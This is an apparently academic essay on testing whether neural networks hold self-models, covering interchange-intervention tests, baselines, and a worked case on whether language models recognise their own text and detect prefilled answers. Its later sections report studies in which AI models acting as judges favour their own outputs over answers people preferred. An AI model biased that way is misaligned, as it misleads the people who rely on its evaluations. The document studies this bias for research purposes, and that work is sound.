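A common way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm starts with an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. The experimenter chooses the map and assigns some of the new numbers to a variable in the algorithm. The network processes two inputs. The experimenter copies the assigned numbers from the second run into the first, turns the list back into activations, and lets the network finish. The score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. Patching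 along a single direction is a special case in which the map rotates the activations.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some map gives a perfect score. They need five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
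- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Because no two inputs produce the same activations, an unrestricted map can identify both inputs exactly. It can turn each swapped list back into whichever activations produce the output that the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the outputs.

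In practice, flexible maps can fit an algorithm even to a network that can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used the same task as Makelov and colleagues, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The maps reached 100% even when the models' weights were random, which left the models unable to do the task. A tester with maps this flexible could probably find B's estimate of its motor in a policy that had never been trained.

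### Restrict the mapping in advance

Philosophers had a similar argument about computation long before anyone could patch a network, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then far too many systems implement far too many computations. David Chalmers replied that a system must also have separate parts that affect one another in the way the computation's parts do. But the swap test is already causal, so the result on unrestricted mappings shows that causal relations aren't enough either, and the mapping itself needs limits. Geiger and colleagues likewise warn that looser limits may let in too many representations.

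Allowing only linear maps excludes the tricks in the theorem, but not every spurious result, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*. For example, a language model might have one direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose an experimenter patches the direction halfway between these two from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The difference in gender also pushes the activations along the verb direction, so the model might write "are" after "the man". It would then look as if the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb. Unlike the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, the verb direction is active in ordinary runs. The researchers found such spurious features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and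 two-digit addition.

The same could happen with a self-model. Suppose the robot that leans towards its weak leg has a policy that pushes harder on whichever side is lower. Its hidden state also records which leg is weak, but the policy ignores that record. A direction that combines the record with the activity that controls pushing would still pass a patching test, and the robot does push harder on its weak side. Holding the robot upright would show that the policy doesn't use the record, because the robot would then act the same way whether or not the leg had been weak.

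A linear limit can also be too strict. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a failure with linear maps may only mean that the limit was wrong. The dilemma they describe is that there is no principled limit to use instead.

### Weigh complexity against prediction

Another reply is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia experiments suggest this is worthwhile. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, so its score doesn't reflect what the model learned. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. Training seems to have put the information into a form that simpler maps can use.

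Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear maps here, but they can't give an argument for the intuition. They note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may be learning some of the task. Researchers who use probes never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues don't expect the change from probes to interventions to settle it.

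An experimenter doesn't need a general theory to test a particular claim, though. Before looking at the trained network, they can set the limit on complexity low enough that the same procedure fails on untrained ones. The evidence is then the difference between the results on trained and untrained networks, as with the baselines for probes.

Another check is to test the map on new cases. The map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names it had not encountered in training, so it isn't enough to hold back some of the data at random. The new cases have to differ in whatever the map could have memorised, such as a robot's body. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that the question of which mappings to accept is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

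### Useful patterns and degrees

According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer chooses how to interpret a system, but the patterns in its behaviour that make the interpretation possible are real. They take this from Dennett, who counts a pattern as real if someone who spots it can describe what happens more briefly than by listing every detail.

This reply is useful if we compare the belief description with the best plainer one. "It stays where it is" already predicts everything a doorstop does, so attributing beliefs about the door to it adds nothing. For B, the description "it takes the motor's strength to be 0.25" predicts both ways B uses g_est. For the improved C, the same description predicts nothing that "k is 2" doesn't, so although the pattern in C's behaviour is real, calling it a belief about the motor adds nothing.

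Thobani proposes a requirement that would have a similar effect. A genuine model's variables must yield predictions about the target that an agent can use to succeed at something. He thinks the good regulator theorems leave this out, since "mappings are relatively cheap". His requirement excludes the putter and the rock, and it also counts against C.

The last reply accepts that having a model is a matter of degree. Virgo and colleagues place the doorstop at one end and the detective at the other, with many simulated and biological agents somewhere between. That seems right, but it can easily make the claim impossible to refute as well, since any disappointing result can count as a low degree. The scale needs a zero that real networks can score. It also has to measure the right thing. If we measure how far a controller's state narrows down the motor's strength, A scores zero, but C scores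 as high as B on the two motors in the table.

### Networks for which the answer is known

All these replies leave the tester with decisions about how simple a map should be, how large an effect should count, and how much of a degree is enough. Comparison networks are the best guide to these decisions. A test should say yes to networks that have the self-model in question and no to networks that don't. How much a yes is worth follows from Bayes' rule:

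odds after a yes = odds before × P(yes | self-model) / P(yes | no self-model).

Suppose a test is positive for 18 of 20 networks with a self-model and 2 of 20 without one. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a network has a self-model by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. If the test is positive for all 40, as a test with unrestricted maps would be, a positive result leaves the odds unchanged.

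For positive cases, experimenters can use networks with self-models built in. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict some of their own activations. Training minimised

w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (â_i − a_i)²,

where L_c is the classification error, a_i is one of n activations, â_i is the network's prediction of it, and the weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Otherwise identical networks without the second task served as the baseline.

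The second task made the networks simpler. The weights in the final layer were less spread out, and the estimated number of parameters the network effectively uses was lower. Both effects generally grew with w_s. Classification accuracy didn't improve, and in the two smallest digit networks the highest settings of w_s ruined it. Before taking these measurements, the researchers removed the outputs that made the predictions, so they compared networks with the same structure.

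These networks are good positive cases for only some tests. In the digit networks, the output layer takes its input directly from the hidden layer it has to predict, so it could predict that layer by copying it. The classification doesn't depend on the predictions either, so a test of whether the network uses them should come out negative. Probes may also work better on these networks merely because the networks are simpler. Checking this would require another baseline made equally simple in some other way, such as through a penalty on large weights.

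Agents with an attention schema are better for calibrating tests of whether a network uses a self-model. An attention schema is an agent's predictive model of its own attention, the process that gives some inputs more weight than others. Premakumar and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that adding one can help an agent control its attention. The benefit was modest for an agent working alone and much larger in tasks that required several agents to cooperate. If an experimenter makes the schema indicate that attention is on the left when it is on the right, an agent that uses the schema should correct in the wrong direction. A test that misses this effect should not be trusted when it finds nothing in an ordinary network. A matching agent built without the schema serves as the negative control.

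*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* provides the most useful set of comparisons. Its system has 24 components whose roles the experimenter knows but the learner is not given. Three are critical, three pairs are redundant, three pairs work only together, and the rest are replaceable, standby, weak or idle. The system disables its own components one or two at a time, and a self-model learns to predict the effects of untested combinations.

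| Comparison | Result | What a good test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the true effects, or from the same effects shuffled among the experiments | Average prediction error of 0.0138 against 0.0740 | A self-model of the components only in the first |
| Predictions choose the action, or a random choice does | Average regret of 0.261 against 0.383 | Use only in the first |
| Learned from 4 pair experiments, or from 56 | Average prediction error of 0.0335 against 0.0148 | A more accurate self-model in the second |

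The shuffled version is a particularly strict negative case. It has the same amount of data and the same set of outcomes, so a positive result on it shows that the test detects the presence of a predictor, not what the predictor is about. The comparison of actions is an equally strict test of whether the network uses its self-model, because only an intervention, not a probe, can distinguish the two versions. The self-model also didn't reliably identify the pairs that work only together, and a test meant to measure accuracy should detect that weakness.

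However, all these self-models are explicit, so the tester may know where to look. A method that finds a variable in a dedicated part could still miss one spread across the hidden state. One remedy would be to write B and the improved C into the weights of two small networks, then mix the activations within each so that no single unit holds g_est or k. The answers would still be known, but the tester would have to find the variables without labels.

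Untrained networks are the usual negative cases. They are easy to make, and they exposed the problem with unrestricted maps. But an untrained network can't do anything well, so a test that separates it from a trained one may only be detecting competence. A harder negative case is a competent network without the self-model, such as a walking policy trained on a single body, which doesn't need to estimate anything about that body. If a test gives positive results as often for this policy as for one that adapts to many bodies, it isn't detecting a self-model of the body.

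### Results that should lower confidence

With tests calibrated in this way, a tester can write down in advance which results would count against the claim and which further result could still justify keeping it. If the tests count against the claim and the further result does not appear, the tester should abandon the claim.

| Result | What it counts against | What could still rescue the claim |
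|---|---|---|
| The network acts the same after a change to its body, although another action would help and it has had time to adapt | The network uses the variable for this behaviour | A different behaviour, named in advance, that does change |
| A probe does no better on the hidden state than on the input, or no better than on an untrained network | The network has worked out the property | A more complex probe that succeeds on the trained network and fails on the untrained one |
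| Giving the variable a false value changes nothing | The network uses the variable | A specified backup, with a large effect only when both are changed |
| A false value changes one behaviour but not the second use on the form | The variable is an estimate and not just a setting | Another use, tested on new data |
| The variable changes as much with the surroundings as with the network | The variable is about the network | A narrower variable that changes only with the network |
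| A false value persists despite evidence against it | The variable tracks the property | Proof that the evidence never reached the network |
| The mapping fails on new bodies or new kinds of input | The mapping describes the network | A new mapping, fixed before a further set of new cases |
| The test also says yes to comparison networks without a self-model | Every earlier yes from that test | A different test that tells the comparison networks apart |

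## A worked case: does a language model register that a text is its own?

A language model's context usually contains both text the model generated and text that people or other programs wrote. Labels indicate who is supposed to have written each part, but they can be wrong. For example, someone can write a prefill, the first few words of the model's answer, and have the model continue from there.

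*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) presents evidence that post-trained language models recognise on-policy text (text they generated themselves). A base model has only learned to predict text that others wrote, and post-training turns it into an assistant. If the claim is right, post-trained models have a small implicit self-model. This is useful to them because a conversation has several speakers, and they need to tell their own text from the rest, much as a network playing Pong needs to tell its own racket from its opponent's.

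### The claim

In the four-part form, the claim looks like this:

- **Property:** whether the model itself generated the text it is reading.
- **Variable:** G. and Lindsey leave open how a model encodes this. The two candidates they test are the hidden state's records of how surprising the last word was and of how uncertain the model is about the next one.
- **Uses:** how confidently the model continues the text, and whether it reports that someone else wrote part of its answer.
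- **Refuting result:** text by another author has the same effects as the model's own text, provided the model finds it equally predictable.

### Entropy and surprise

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The output entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

is the measure that Conant and Ashby applied to outcomes, but in nats instead of bits because the logarithms are natural. The higher it is, the less certain the model is about the next token. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69 nats. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33.

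A model's surprise at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If there are two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the likely one has a surprise of 0.11 nats and the unlikely one 2.30. When the model picks tokens according to these probabilities, its average surprise is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 nats, which equals its entropy. An author who chose the unlikely token half the time would produce an average surprise of 1.20 nats, while one who always chose the likely token would produce only 0.11, less than the model's own average. Low surprise is therefore evidence that the model wrote a text, but other authors can produce it too.

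### Each model is most confident on its own text

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages. This comparison changes the topic, style and format as well as the author, so G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The other four models were therefore not most confident on Llama's answers, as they should have been if those answers were simply easier to predict.

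The result was the same when the researchers told all five models to write and read as a pirate, or as a scientist. Llama was also most confident on its own answers when the chat format presented them as the user's words or there was no chat format. The gap was largest when the answers appeared in the Assistant's turn, so the label and the source of the text both affect Llama's confidence.

The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, through its training. The effect was absent in the base model and appeared after training on example answers, but only in the Assistant's turn. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers extended it to the other formats. Surprisingly, these two stages produced the effect even though neither trained the model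 on answers it was generating at the time.

The negative results are less clear than they look because the comparison texts came from the five larger post-trained models, whose answers may be unusually predictable. A base model's own text is more varied, so it could appear less predictable than theirs even if the base model did register authorship. Comparing base models with one another would remove this difference.

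In another experiment, G. and Lindsey kept the text the same and changed the request before it. They took openings such as "Haggis is", which the model had produced when asked to describe haggis, and placed each one either after that request or after a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. In all eight subjects they tried, the post-trained model was less certain over the next few hundred tokens when the opening followed the broader request. The base model showed the reverse.

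This is probably because the post-trained model had already settled on a subject. Its 50 answers to each open request covered far fewer subjects than the base model's. Because it had generated the haggis opening itself, authorship alone should have had a similar effect in both positions. Its confidence seems to depend on whether the words fit what it was about to generate.

### What the hidden state records

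To look for the two candidate variables, G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's hidden states by the surprise of the token just read, then by the entropy of the next prediction, and averaged each group. As either quantity increased, the averages moved along an ordered curve, so both can be read from the hidden state. Being able to read them is weak evidence that the model registers authorship. The network has to compute its next prediction anyway, and that prediction determines the entropy, so we should expect to be able to decode entropy, just as we would expect to decode a policy's next action.

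The curves for on-policy text, however, ran nearly perpendicular to those for other text. This was still true when the experimenters kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced only the Assistant's turns with text from Qwen-2.5-3B. The hidden state therefore differs systematically between the two kinds of text. But Qwen-2.5-3B is much smaller than Llama, so its answers probably also differed in quality and style.

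In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) probed directly for authorship. They had small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to separate its summaries from human ones. Their baseline was perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect separation.

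| Model | Activations, with the original prompt | Perplexity, with the original prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 99.7 | 99.99 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 52.3 |

Without the prompt, perplexity separated the summaries no better than chance, but the classifier using the activations still separated them almost perfectly. The activations must therefore contain information about the text besides its perplexity. But humans wrote all the comparison texts, so the classifier may only be detecting that a machine wrote the summary. To show more than that, it would need to separate Llama's summaries from those of other models.

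### Changing surprise changes confidence

G. and Lindsey next tested whether surprise affects entropy. They kept a context fixed, added one token of their choice, and measured how the output entropy changed. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it and S the token's surprise, then approximately

(H′ − H)/H = a·(S − H)/H + β.

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the entropy of the next prediction, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero except in the chat format, where it was strongly negative, so entropy dropped even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

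They then changed the hidden state directly. Pushing it towards the averages for high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing it towards those for low surprise lowered it, by roughly as much as the difference in surprise between the groups. Pushing it along the on-policy entropy directions over a range of 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The hidden state's record of entropy is thus easy to decode but seems to have little effect on the output, while its record of surprise does affect the output. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because they changed layers 0 to 39 for surprise and only layers 4 to 20 for entropy.

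This mechanism could explain the five-model result without any record of authorship. Another model's answer will often contain tokens to which Llama assigned low probability, and each of them makes Llama's predictions of what follows less certain. Llama's own answer contains fewer of them. The base model has the mechanism as well. When it generated text at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, the entropy of its predictions fell as the text went on.

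Surprise is also a poor candidate for a variable about authorship. It measures how well the text fits the model's predictions, so it depends on both the model and the text, just as g_est mixes the motor with the track. To test for such a variable, an experimenter would have to change the model's record of who wrote the text while keeping surprise the same. G. and Lindsey did not do this.

### What the model reports

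The second use of the claim is in the model's own report. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance someone had prefilled its answer. It had to answer a question and then report whether this had happened.

For every token it reads, the model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that carry information about it to later tokens. The experimenters swapped the stored keys and values for the user's request and left the answer alone. In one test, the model had freely chosen a food and correctly reported no prefill. When the experimenters replaced the stored request to think of a food with one to describe haggis, the model reported a prefill. The swap worked in all eight subjects when the experimenters could choose when to make it, and in five when they made it at the first token.

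The reverse test used five subjects in which the model detected a real prefill with probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99. Swapping in the request that matched the prefill lowered the probability to 0.16 in one subject and below 0.01 in the other four. The swap still lowered the probability when it was made after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the request with the answer only just before giving its verdict.

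G. and Lindsey interpret the stored request as containing the model's intention. Lindsey has proposed a similar comparison between earlier intentions and finished text in Claude. But a reader with no access to the model's intentions could also conclude that something was wrong, because an essay about pizza is a strange reply to a request to describe haggis. The reverse test is harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food, although "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin. A fairer test would use two equally natural openings, one with the food the model usually picks and one with a food it rarely picks.

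The experimenters also split the swap's effect into the part along the entropy and surprise directions and the remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. So the variable that changes the model's confidence does not produce its verdict about prefills.

This separation may not hold for every report about authorship. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) describes a test in which the same Llama model judged whether it had written a short summary. On average, it gave a probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Pushing the hidden state towards low upcoming entropy raised both figures to about 0.99, and pushing it the other way lowered both to about 0.05. Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary. When G. applied the push only at the summary's own tokens,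 the model never claimed to have written a human summary. The push may therefore have changed how likely the model was to claim any text, rather than how it perceived this one.

A model's reports can also leave out information that it has. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten leading models of the time judged whether they had written texts of about 100 or 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. A model that followed this policy would answer "no" even if its hidden state contained useful evidence.

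### The model's turn or the model's text

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a variable that affects both self-reports and other behaviour, though it concerns a different property. The study placed the same text in the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or a system message, and compared the hidden states of 25 open models. In 13 of them, the hidden states distinguished the Assistant's version from the other two. Seven of those 13 also named themselves as the writer when asked. None of the 12 models without this distinction in their hidden states recognised the Assistant's message as their own.

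The researchers then edited eight directions per layer in six of the models. When they changed an Assistant message's values along these directions to what they would have been in a user's message, the models stopped claiming the message as their own. The opposite edit made the models claim the user's messages, though in some models the effect was small. Editing random directions had much less effect.

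The same edits changed how the models played a number-guessing game. One message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. If the model had written that message, it should tell the other player to go ahead; otherwise it should guess. Nobody asked the models who wrote the message, but in those that could play the game properly, the edits changed which role they took. The improved controller C lacked this kind of second use.

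However, the models had not written these texts. The variable tracks which speaker the conversation assigns a message to, and that information is already in the input. Formatting can also have a large effect. Li and colleagues found that when one model answered without reasoning first, removing an empty reasoning block from the Assistant's message lowered the model's probability of claiming that message from 0.79 to 0.10. Even so, these models represent a fact about their place in the conversation, use that representation in more than one way, and act wrongly when an experimenter makes it false. This is better evidence for a self-model than the authorship results.

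### Authorship or predictability

The main rival explanation is that models register only whether a text is predictable or familiar. Research on models as judges supports this explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' choices between two chatbot answers with people's choices. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

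Wataoka and colleagues then examined perplexity in six smaller judges. Most of these favoured answers with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. In four of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. On this explanation, a model favours its own answers only because they are usually more predictable to it. But they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so the explanation remains untested for that model.

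Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggest instead that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Without special training, GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of two other models and humans 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries increased as their recognition improved. In one of two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even if the label was wrong. Only the labels had changed, so the predictability of the summaries can't explain why the preference reversed. Still, Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same model writes and judges the text, and do not claim that the model represents itself.

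*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were all highly predictable to the judge. The judge still favored its own outputs, with a preference ratio of 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no preference. So predictability doesn't explain all of the preference on coding tasks, though it may on health questions.

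Explicit judgements of authorship seem to depend even less on perplexity. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave the model two texts at a time and asked which one it had written. On one dataset, its own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs. Yet across all their comparisons, perplexity was at most weakly correlated with the model's choices, and the model would usually have been more accurate if it had relied on perplexity.

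They also found a direction in the hidden state that seems to represent "self". Adding it at the right layers made the model attribute nearly any text to itself, and subtracting it made the model attribute almost none. Removing it lowered the share of texts the model attributed to itself from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the direction only at the text's tokens, and not at the answer's position, also changed the model's answer. The direction barely affected yes-or-no answers to an unrelated question, so it isn't just a tendency to agree.

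However, cheerful, conversational texts activated this direction most, and unpleasant or technical ones activated it least. Once Ackerman and Panickssery made all texts the same length, the model could hardly tell its own from those of other chat models, though it could still tell its own from human ones. The "self" direction may therefore represent something closer to "text in the style of a chat assistant".

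The larger Llama model that G. studied shows a similar pattern. It almost never claimed to have written famous passages such as Shakespeare, although they had very low entropy for it, so its claims don't depend on predictability alone. They don't follow actual authorship either, since the model was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as that it had written its own. It gave a probability of 0.89 to having written a summary that it wrote in the role of a librarian, but only 0.05 for one that it wrote as a pirate. It seems to recognise the default Assistant's writing.

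A simple formula shows how authorship and predictability are related. For a text x, the evidence that the model wrote it rather than someone else is

ln P(x | model) − ln P(x | other author).

Predictability supplies only the first term, the model's surprise at the text. Suppose two passages each have a total surprise of 20 nats for the model. If the first would have a surprise of 30 nats under the other author's predictions, the difference is 10, which favours the model as the author by about 22,000 to 1. If the second would have a surprise of 12, the difference is −8, which favours the other author by about 3,000 to 1. A model that registers authorship should treat the two passages differently, while one that registers only predictability should treat them the same.

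G. suggests that Llama makes a comparison like this. When Llama plays a distinctive character, the best predictor of whether it claims a text as its own is how much more predictable the text is for that character than for the default Assistant. G. does not identify the mechanism, and there seems to be no fixed author to compare the default Assistant with.

A model could also make this comparison for any author it knows. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 17% of reviews that didn't cite the reviewer's own work. G. found that recognition of famous authors shares several features with recognition of Llama's own text, including the layers where the answer appears. If a model recognises its own writing just as it recognises a novelist's, that isn't enough for a self-model. The model also has to treat that author as itself, for example by taking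 responsibility for promises in the text.

### Verdict by criterion

| Criterion | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour depends on whether the text is the model's own | Five models are each most confident on their own answers | Met, but predictability could explain it |
| The hidden state contains a variable for this | Surprise and entropy are decodable, and activations separate a model's summaries from human ones | Met for surprise, open for authorship |
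| The model uses the variable | Steering along surprise changes output entropy | Met for surprise |
| The same variable has a second use | The verdict on prefills doesn't depend on the surprise directions | Not met |
| The variable is about the model itself | The larger Llama disowns its pirate text and claims the base model's | Not shown |
| The claim could fail | The effect is absent in small models and in a base model | Partly met, since the comparison texts may have hidden an effect |

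The evidence supports the claim that the model has an implicit variable for how well a text fits its predictions, and that it uses this variable to set its confidence. The evidence does not yet support an implicit self-model of authorship. The model's explicit reports draw on more than predictability, but they seem to be about the Assistant's style or how well an answer fits a request.

### An experiment to separate the readings

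The most direct test would compare the model's own text with another author's text that it finds equally predictable. The experimenter would have another model write many answers to the same questions, then pair each of Llama's answers with one that has the same length and nearly the same token-by-token surprisal for Llama. The same new paragraph would follow every answer, so that any difference in the entropy of Llama's predictions on that paragraph had to come from the preceding text. The experimenter would also ask Llama who wrote each answer.

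| Text | If the model registers only predictability | If the model registers authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ordinary answer | treats it as its own | treats it as its own |
| Another author's answer, equally predictable | treats it as its own | treats it as someone else's |
| Its own answer, made surprising by random word choices | treats it as someone else's | treats it as its own |
| A famous passage it has memorised | treats it as its own | treats it as someone else's |

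Existing results for G.'s Llama model already fill in part of this table. The model classifies famous passages as not its own, as the authorship reading predicts. But its confidence that it wrote its own answers falls when their word choices are very random, as the predictability reading predicts. Its output entropy is low on memorised text as well as on its own, so the implicit signal may depend on predictability even if the explicit reports depend on something else. The experimenter should therefore score the signal and the reports separately.

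The other author should also be a chat assistant, since Llama might otherwise succeed by recognising the style that assistants share. A model very similar to Llama would be the hardest case. But if the experimenter keeps only the other author's most Llama-like answers, the texts may contain no evidence of who wrote them. A classifier that has learned both authors' styles should still be able to tell the texts in each pair apart. Otherwise, Llama's failure would not be evidence about whether it registers authorship.
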